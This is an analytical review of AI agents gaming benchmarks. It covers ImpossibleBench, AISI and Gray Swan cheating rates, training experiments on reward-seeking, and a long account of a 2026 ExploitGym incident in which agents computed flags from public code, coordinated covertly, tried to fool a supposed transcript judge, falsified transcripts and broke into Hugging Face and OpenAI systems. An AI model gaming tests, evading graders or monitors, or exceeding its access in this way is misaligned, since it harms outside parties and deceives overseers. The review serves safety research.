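Cheating was more common on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Gui, however, counted attempts to recover an answer and found them concentrated on the hardest problems. Both results could be right, because a harder task may make an agent more likely to try cheating but less likely to succeed at it.

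#### The effect of the prompt

The researchers tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, all of which prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest prompt also told the model to pass every test. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, rather than write code to fit that test. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. o3's fell from above 85% to 33%.

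An instruction to pass every test cannot explain the high cheating rates, although a model that obeys one is arguably doing as it was told. Both models cheated more than 85% of the time even under the second-loosest prompt, which asked only for code that matched the description. A clear instruction about what to do with a faulty test seems to have mattered more.

Prompts had less effect on SWE-bench. All the rates above come from strict prompts, and a looser one raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help worked better for OpenAI's models, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

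By contrast, allowing repeated submissions with feedback slightly raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 33% to 38% on average, perhaps because some agents cheated only after an honest attempt had failed.

#### The effect of access to the tests

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Agents could still use read-only tests to learn what the code had to do, and the cheating rate fell most for models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing special cases or rigging comparisons.

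Remembering the real SWE-bench fix didn't help the agents, because the researchers had altered the tests so that it would fail. An agent needed general knowledge of Python to build the shortcut, but it also had to see what the altered test required. ImpossibleBench therefore provides strong evidence that models will exploit tests they can read, but almost none about how they use facts remembered from a benchmark's paper or data files.

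A pass proves that the agent's code violates the description, but not that the agent meant to cheat. In one task, the description asked for a fix to Django's use of outdated option names, while the altered test expected an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, and the older Claude Opus 4, acting as monitor, accepted the explanation. Claude monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where agents could more easily give plausible explanations.

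### Cheating on tasks that can be solved

An agent given an impossible task must either cheat or fail, a choice it rarely faces in practice. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* criticises ImpossibleBench for this reason, arguing that it tests whether models exploit bad specifications rather than how they handle real challenges. The post reports that models also cheated on GSO, a benchmark of realistic tasks that involve making existing software faster. Some overfitted their code to the tests, and others exploited the evaluation software. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding test designed to leave room for reward hacking, also found explicit cases of it in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

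Agents can also learn shortcuts from one another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate's work was available. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

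The agents in the first round had to think of the cheat themselves. Later agents found a working example in the shared record, so they didn't need prior knowledge of benchmarks or graders. The example may also have changed their view of what was acceptable, but agents copied rejected cheats too, which suggests that this was not the whole explanation.

### AISI's comparison of five models

AISI measured cheating in 2026 in its own simulated hacking tests, in which an agent has to find a flag. No prompt encouraged the models to cheat. An automated monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, and AISI checked it against cases that people had identified by hand. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

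| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Unlike ImpossibleBench's rates, they include failed attempts, so a model does not score higher just because its shortcuts work more often. This may partly explain why AISI found no clear trend with capability, while Zhong and colleagues found one.

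With 475 runs, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. It is less likely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Both Anthropic models had lower rates than all three OpenAI models. This fits AISI's view that training methods matter more than capability, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

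The models drew on several kinds of knowledge. Some searched the internet for solutions, which makes sense if you know that people publish walkthroughs of hacking exercises. Others probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the flag, which requires only the general idea that a grader must have the answer somewhere. Still others attacked machines other than the target, including the one they were running on, relying mainly on exploring the environment and on the hacking skills the task called for.

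In the most serious attempt, one model was working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. It wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, in contrast to o3's ten admissions to METR. However, AISI and METR asked different questions, and the rules of a hacking exercise are easier to misunderstand than an instruction to make a program faster.

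Written reasoning was not a reliable guide to cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote anything about the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Baker and colleagues' monitor did much better with written reasoning, but it was looking for two repeated tricks in coding tasks, whereas the models AISI tested used many methods.

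### Gray Swan's comparison

The widest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. It launched a public tracker in December 2026, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in its reward-hacking test. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates for nine of the models show the range:

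| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are small. A single scenario where a model always cheats adds four points to its average, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and the two at the bottom is far too large to be noise. It also shows that training a capable agent need not lead to frequent cheating, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available.

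Part of the improvement could come from models recognising the scenarios as tests. In peralice's experiment, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut much less often when the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark. A low score on Gray Swan's test is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves in such scenarios than of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking covers much more than tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. An agent that knows nothing about graders could delete a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, which would meet the literal request but harm the people it was meant to help.

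Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so the models are unlikely to have used remembered facts about this benchmark. The models could still use general knowledge of graders and whatever they found in the environment. The rates therefore mainly measure how readily a model takes an available shortcut.

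## The ExploitGym incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents took a security benchmark called ExploitGym. They could not see their grader, whereas o3 could usually read the scoring code when it tampered with METR's graders. The agents relied instead on the benchmark's published paper, and concluded from it that a grader would read the transcripts of their actions and reject any answer they had cheated to get. OpenAI was not running this check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get past it, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked.

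### How ExploitGym scores an attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn the flaw into an attack that runs code without permission, and prove it has done so by retrieving a flag, a secret string that only such an attack should be able to reach.

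An agent needs more than the flag to pass, because real programs often have several flaws and the agent may find an easier one than the one it is supposed to use. A second AI agent therefore acts as a judge, reading the transcript and the attack code and passing the run only if the attack relied on the named flaw.

This check substantially lowered the published scores. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed only 120 tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 but passed only 157. A judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on all 58 runs they had labelled, and one using Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. An agent that cheated on the published version of ExploitGym would therefore have run a serious risk of being caught.

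### Why many of the tasks are impossible

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot exploit about 30 to 40% of the targets through the intended flaw.

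Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these were not deliberately made impossible. A flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it, and even experts can find it hard to tell whether it does. Most ExploitGym tasks come from bug reports that show how to trigger a flaw, not how to exploit it. Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every task, and they list unexploitable flaws among the possible reasons for an agent's failure. In one task from the incident, the flaw corrupted only data that the program then threw away, so an attacker could gain nothing from it.

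OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The authors' estimate implies a related but higher figure of roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks. The missing check may explain much of the difference, because a grader that checks only the flag counts a task as solved even if the agent used the wrong flaw.

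### How the agents came to fear a check that did not exist

OpenAI restarted its security tests on July 7 and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The company meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

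On the evening of July 8, an agent that had judged its task impossible noticed that it shared a server with other agents and left them a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were trading messages on the server. Some agents had also got onto the internet, where they read the ExploitGym paper and the benchmark's code on GitHub.

The public material showed how the benchmark generates its flags. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that the agents could compute the flag for any task. Another later captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the computed one. In a short summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

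The agents could have submitted their computed flags at that point, but they held back because of the paper's description of the judge. OpenAI quotes a message from the board: "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents had plainly taken this from the paper, in which Wang and colleagues call capturing the flag "necessary but not sufficient" for success.

The task instructions also gave the agents reason to expect trouble. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told agents to use only the named flaw and said they would fail if they used any other approach. The paper added a believable account of how a grader would enforce that rule.

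The agents then guessed that the judge would search each transcript for the first appearance of the flag and check how the agent had obtained it. If so, the judge would catch an agent that had already seen its computed flag, even if the agent later staged a convincing attack. Agents in this position called themselves "poisoned". One of them was the most active organiser on the board. It had a large remaining budget and assigned hundreds of pieces of work to other agents. This work was mainly aimed at swapping the target program for an easier one, disguising the transcripts or interfering with the grading.

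OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting what they had computed. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame" and notes that many agents kept working on the Hugging Face attack days after finding the correct flag.

The mistake lasted partly because the agents could not easily test it. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so one that submitted a computed flag could not tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to send information about the scorer back to the board. By July 13, their efforts had clearly revealed no more than the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

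The agents had read the paper correctly but wrongly assumed that OpenAI was running the benchmark as published. Companies often adapt benchmarks to their own systems, and OpenAI had left out the detail that mattered most to the agents.

### From the scorer to Hugging Face

Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. During those days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

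The 1,200 were a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never appeared on the board, so their absence does not show that they would have refused. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few declined for that reason, and OpenAI quotes one as writing, "clearly unethical. We won't."

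Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, described models fixated on finding solutions to ExploitGym, which they took from a Hugging Face database. The August reports focused much more on the scorer. In these accounts, the agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that Hugging Face might hold, which might show how the scorer treated those runs.

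Wijk and colleagues reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both. The categories also overlap in meaning, because an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy a solution or to learn about the scorer. The figures support the investigators' view that the scorer was the more common interest, but they don't show that agents had lost interest in finding answers.

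The agents seem to have gained little from the break-in that would help them fool a scorer. Activity fell on July 12 after many agents stopped running at the same time, probably because of an outside process.

### Did the benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked the investigators whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, and they concluded that it had, in several ways. An impossible task pushes an agent to look widely for ways to cheat. Because ExploitGym uses existing software, agents think of downloading other versions or looking for attack instructions online, and this led them to the shared server where they found one another. The paper then gave them a reason to care about their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also point to OpenAI's decision to run a huge number of agents at once, allowing some to continue for days.

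OpenAI's data support the claim about impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that its models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Some of that gap may be due to time rather than frustration, because an agent that cannot finish a task keeps working and has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

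The benchmark alone was not enough to cause the attacks on outside systems. When OpenAI later gave agents ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, their tendency to attack such systems fell by a factor of more than 100. In its technical report, OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training, saying that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that some of it earned rewards.

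From July 13 to July 19, agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. An agent that can read the real grader doesn't have to infer its rules from a paper. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, after a security alert.

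### The limits of the investigation

The investigators had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the inquiry. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly all of their data came from the week of July 7. The inquiry did not cover the earlier message boards in training or the later attack on OpenAI's systems.

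The report also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can explain how the benchmark contributed but can't compare that contribution with the effect of training. Readers have to rely on OpenAI for information about that effect, and OpenAI has an interest in how people assign blame.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They note that it cut some context about how the research model was trained and used. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish to keep companies willing to invite such reviews affected some drafting and editing decisions.

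The transcript analysis is the weakest part of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the team had six days on site, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were analyzing. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

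This matters more for motives than for events. The messages on the board record what agents told one another, but explaining why an agent joined requires someone to interpret its reasoning. Still, OpenAI's separate account also describes agents as preoccupied with the scorer, and the messages it quotes are hard to read any other way.

### What the agents read and what they already knew

The incident is strong evidence that agents will act on a benchmark's documentation, but most of what they knew about ExploitGym seems to have come from reading during the run:

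| What the agents knew or believed | Most likely source | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| They had to use the named flaw | Task instructions | Yes, but OpenAI's grader did not enforce it |
| How to compute the flags | Public paper and code, read during the run | Yes |
| A judge would read their transcripts | Public paper, read during the run | Only of the published version |
| Other agents were working nearby | Traces on a shared server | Yes |
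| Hugging Face might hold benchmark data | General knowledge from training | Yes |

The research model is very unlikely to have learned about ExploitGym in pretraining, because Wang and colleagues released the paper in May 2026 and OpenAI began the model's reinforcement learning, which came after pretraining, in May or June. An agent could conceivably have found the paper during reinforcement learning, since some agents got onto the internet then too, but according to OpenAI the paper was read in July.

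As with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the agents probably knew what to look for and where because of general knowledge from training. During a training run in May, an agent that was missing a file for an unrelated task searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that the task might have come from there. The agents in July did not need to be taught anything about ExploitGym to have the same idea.

Reinforcement learning may also have taught the research model to look for other agents. OpenAI trained it to work with other agents through an official tool, and found that in rare cases agents had learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then rewarded this behaviour. This habit would have helped one agent's interpretation of the paper spread to hundreds of others, most of which could have picked up the belief about the judge from the board without opening the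 paper.

OpenAI could test how much the paper mattered by giving agents the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed environment and supplying the paper to only some of them. Both groups would need identical instructions, because the instructions already warned agents that other approaches would fail. If the agents without the paper just submitted their computed flags, that would suggest that the description of the judge had led agents to attempt a much larger attack instead of a quick cheat.

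## Whether the knowledge causes the gaming

Giving the ExploitGym paper to some agents and withholding it from others would test the effect of one document on one set of tasks. The general claim is that, with access and training held fixed, a model that knows more about a benchmark or its grader games it more:

effect of knowledge = gaming rate with the knowledge − gaming rate without it

Both gaming rates have to be measured on the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available. The two models also need the same training, except for the documents that supply the knowledge. Otherwise one might game more because its training rewarded gaming.

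The claim that knowledge of benchmarks causes gaming can be true even if agents often find shortcuts without that knowledge, as long as agents that have it use shortcuts more often.

### Why rising gaming rates are weak evidence

Any rise in gaming among newer models could have several causes. These models have read more about benchmarks, but they are also more skilled, have more tools and have been trained differently.

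Suppose an agent games a task only if it knows of a shortcut, can reach it, tries it and makes it work. If the four chances are independent, multiplying them gives the gaming rate. An old model games 4% of tasks and a new one 8%, and each of the last four rows in this invented example would explain the increase:

| Model | Knows of a shortcut | Can reach it | Tries it | Makes it work | Gaming rate |
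|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 40% | 25% | 80% | 4% |
| New model, more knowledge | 100% | 40% | 25% | 80% | 8% |
| New model, more access | 50% | 80% | 25% | 80% | 8% |
| New model, more willing | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 8% |
| New model, less knowledge but more access and willingness | 40% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 8% |

A tester usually sees only the last column. In the last row, the gaming rate doubles even though the new model has less knowledge of shortcuts than the old one.

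A flat trend is just as hard to interpret. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, but benchmark knowledge could have raised the cheating rate while better training lowered it. To separate these effects, researchers have to change only what a model has read or believes.

### Documents about a model that cheats

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in a 2025 paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large collections of documents, one describing a fictional Claude that often hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that never does. Neither collection contained examples of hacking. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks designed to elicit hacking.

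In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. But the documents about a cheating Claude did not increase hacking in one of the larger models, and the researchers could not explain why.

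Both collections discussed reward hacking and used its vocabulary about equally often, so exposure to the topic cannot explain why one raised the rate and the other lowered it. The cheating collection was longer (150 million tokens against 92 million), but most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

These tasks defined hacking loosely. When the task was to describe an abstract artwork, for example, pretentious language without real content could count. A stricter test gave models simple Python problems along with the grading code, which had a flaw, described in its comments, that let a submission replace the test function. After light training in answer format, the Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither collection.

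All the models in the Python test could see the shortcut, so the documents must have affected their willingness to use it. The documents changed the models' picture of how Claude behaves, but they supplied no item knowledge, benchmark knowledge or grading knowledge, the three kinds that help a model find a shortcut. News reports about cheating models might have a similar effect on later models, although Hu and colleagues used far more text on the subject than a model would normally encounter.

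More realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Models stopped, or almost stopped, trying to replace the test function, though small increases in the milder kinds of hacking remained. The researchers then took models that had become well behaved and trained them with reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them began to hack more, and those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. What a model has read may therefore have little visible effect until it is trained further.

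### Documents about particular shortcuts

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge closer to the kind at issue. They trained it on documents describing specific ways to cheat in real coding environments, then put it through reinforcement learning in those environments. They mainly studied what happened after a model had learned to hack. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), hacking on coding tasks led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage of safety research.

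The design is less informative about whether the documents caused the hacking. Testing that would require a comparison with models that had the same access to the shortcuts and the same rewards but had not read the documents. Jose and Stastny's independent version of the experiment comes close to providing this comparison.

Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are deliberately wrong. A model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly. Some runs started from the ordinary model, and others from a version first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

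Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps of reinforcement learning. Without them, models learned to hack more slowly and less reliably. But the runs that did learn ended up hacking about 100% of the time, with or without the documents. The documents seem to have made models learn to hack sooner and more reliably, with no visible effect on the final rate of hacking in runs that learned it.

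The ceiling of 100% may hide a difference that would appear in a less tempting environment. The documents also gave the model facts about the hacks and described them favourably, and Jose and Stastny think that both contributed. The facts may have added little, because the prompts in both groups already hinted at the same shortcuts. If so, the speed-up is better evidence for the effect of attitude than of knowledge.

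Their results also show that a model can reliably repeat a claim without the claim shaping its later behaviour as expected, so its answers to questions may be a poor measure of its beliefs. After reading the documents, the model described hacking as acceptable and kept saying so when challenged. The documents were meant to stop hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour, but after reinforcement learning this model behaved worse than one that had never read them.

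### Beliefs about what the grader wants

Another way to study the effect of knowledge is to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this to measure "reward-seeking", the extent to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

In one version, they trained the first copy on documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks:

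grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. If the documents had increased the use of comprehensions merely by mentioning them, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

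The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. As a control, they tested conflicts between two other parties, such as users and a fictional EU regulation. Those gaps changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to any authority they had read about.

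A more serious test involved a choice between honesty and finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. This time the documents described either task completion or honesty as what the grader rewards, with OpenAI's leadership preferring the other:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
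|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Nearly all of the 78 points came from the other copy, which became much more honest. A belief about the grader clearly changed behaviour, but in this case mostly by preventing cheating.

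Both versions of o3 had read the same kinds of documents and faced the same task, yet the belief mattered about five times as much late in training. Training appears to have changed how much the model used what it believed, so it may be a mistake to treat knowledge and reinforcement learning as competing explanations.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies were known. The average grader gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that the hacking was less ingrained in that model.

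The knowledge in these experiments was false information, invented by the researchers, about which outputs a grader rewards. Most shortcuts in real benchmarks depend instead on how a grader works or where the answers are stored. Choosing one style of loop over another is also harmless. The promise-breaking task is closer to benchmark gaming, since the model reached its goal by a method it had agreed not to use.

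*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the growth in reward-seeking on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course and covered one family of models, but it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect seen in o3.

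### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

The simplest alternative explanation, which doesn't require knowledge of particular benchmarks, is that models game tests because training rewarded them for it. The `SkipTest` trick spread during OpenAI's training because it worked on many tasks, and Gui attributes agents' searches for leaked fixes to environments that once rewarded such searches.

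Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of selection with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone could recognise from the output alone, such as exiting before the tests run, the change in its average level over one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* measures the trait in an output, and *ω* is that output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if training makes outputs with the trait more likely.

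Suppose 10% of a model's attempts game the tests, so that *s* is 1 for those attempts and 0 for the rest. If a training step makes each gamed attempt 1.5 times as likely, the rate rises to 15%. The covariance gives the same answer:

(0.10 × 1.5) − (0.10 × 1) = 0.05

If only 0.1% of attempts were gamed at the start, the same step would add 0.05 percentage points. If no attempts were gamed, it would add nothing, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an action the model never tries.

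Training can change a trait that the reward doesn't directly favour. The researchers trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems whose prompts included someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions still changed during training, and the equation closely tracked the change. The equation is an exact identity, so a good fit confirms that the researchers could estimate its terms in a real model, but it doesn't explain why a trait goes along with reward.

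The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict behaviour. Its formula multiplies how common a behaviour is by how much better than average it scores, which gives the push that behaviour gets from a batch of training. If two tricks score equally well, one that appears in 10% of attempts gets ten times the push of one that appears in 1%. According to the report, both quantities together predicted changes during reinforcement learning more accurately than only how common a behaviour was beforehand.

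Under these formulas, pretraining has a role even when reward is the main cause of gaming. A model that has read about a trick may occasionally try it, and training can then make the trick common. Without that knowledge, the model may take much longer to produce the trick by chance, or may never produce it. This fits Jose and Stastny's finding that documents made hacking appear earlier without changing its final rate.

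The effect of benchmark documents would then depend on how obscure the shortcut is. Any model that can program already knows what `sys.exit(0)` does, so reading one more benchmark paper should hardly affect how often it tries that. But a model is much less likely to think of decoding BrowseComp's answer file, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, if it doesn't know that benchmarks publish such files.

No experiment described here tests reinforcement learning on a model without relevant knowledge. In Jose and Stastny's runs, the prompt hinted at the shortcuts, and in OpenAI's, the model had learned Python in pretraining. Strong evidence shows that reward can make rare gaming routine, but it doesn't show where the first attempts come from.

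### Why varied training might favour general reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning could teach a model a separate trick for each environment or one habit that works in most of them, such as working out what the grader checks and satisfying those checks. The second would worry test designers more, because the habit would carry over to a benchmark the model had never read about.

*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, puts forward the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

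Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick specific to that environment can earn reward up to 1,000 times. If the developer spreads them over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward only about ten times, but the habit of looking for what the grader checks can still earn reward in all 1,000 attempts.

The post explores the hypothesis with a simple simulation in which each attempt either does or does not involve reasoning about reward, and both approaches improve with practice. Reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still win if there were enough environments. This result depended on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local skills do.

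The post describes several of the simulation's assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does nothing to improve a reward-seeker's performance on it. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour any skill that carries over, so more variety could also produce a model that is just better at the tasks.

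*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Arguments about such changes have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test them.

The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training is consistent with the hypothesis about variety but does not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared early and late points in one run rather than runs that differed in variety. The result for Olmo 3 is no clearer. A proper test would be to train copies of a model on, say, 10 and 1,000 environments for the same number of steps and measure the grader gap in each.

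If the hypothesis is correct, it weakens the case for benchmark knowledge as the main cause of gaming, because a general reward-seeker could work out most of what it needs during the task. But such a model would also make more use of any facts it remembered about a grader, as the late version of o3 did with the beliefs it had been taught.

### Impossible tasks and shortcuts found by exploring

Sometimes the task may cause most of the gaming. In ImpossibleBench, a stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of problems. The model had the same knowledge under both prompts, so knowledge cannot explain the difference.

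That is strong evidence that instructions matter, but it does not limit how much knowledge could matter. A model needs to know some way to cheat before a loose prompt can lead it to cheat. GPT-5 already knew enough Python to do so, so the prompt could make nearly all the difference. On a task with a more obscure shortcut, a model that did not know the shortcut might be unable to cheat under any prompt.

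Impossible tasks also complicate the training experiments. The tests in Jose and Stastny's experiment were wrong, so the model could earn reward only by cheating. If the model could also earn reward with honest solutions, documents about shortcuts might have a larger effect on the final rate of cheating, or none at all.

Agents may also discover shortcuts by exploring, without having read about them. Højmark and colleagues give an example from o3's training run in which a model found a hidden file called `grader.py` in its working environment. The file checked for a particular piece of text-processing code, so the model added that code to its answer, although the code was irrelevant to the task. The model would have known from general knowledge what a file with that name was for, but it learned what the grader checked for by reading the file. The researchers chose this case for its clarity,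 so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues on theoretical grounds that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. On this view, exploration and knowledge are hard to treat as rival explanations of gaming, because what an agent has read affects where it explores, such as which folders it opens first. The two explanations make different predictions only when what the agent has read would lead it to look somewhere it otherwise would not.

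### When knowing about the test improves behaviour

A model that recognises a test may game it less, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when a line in its prompt identified the environment as a benchmark. Whether recognition raises or lowers the gaming rate may depend on the purpose the model infers for the test, since a coding benchmark seems to reward passing and a test of cheating seems to reward restraint.

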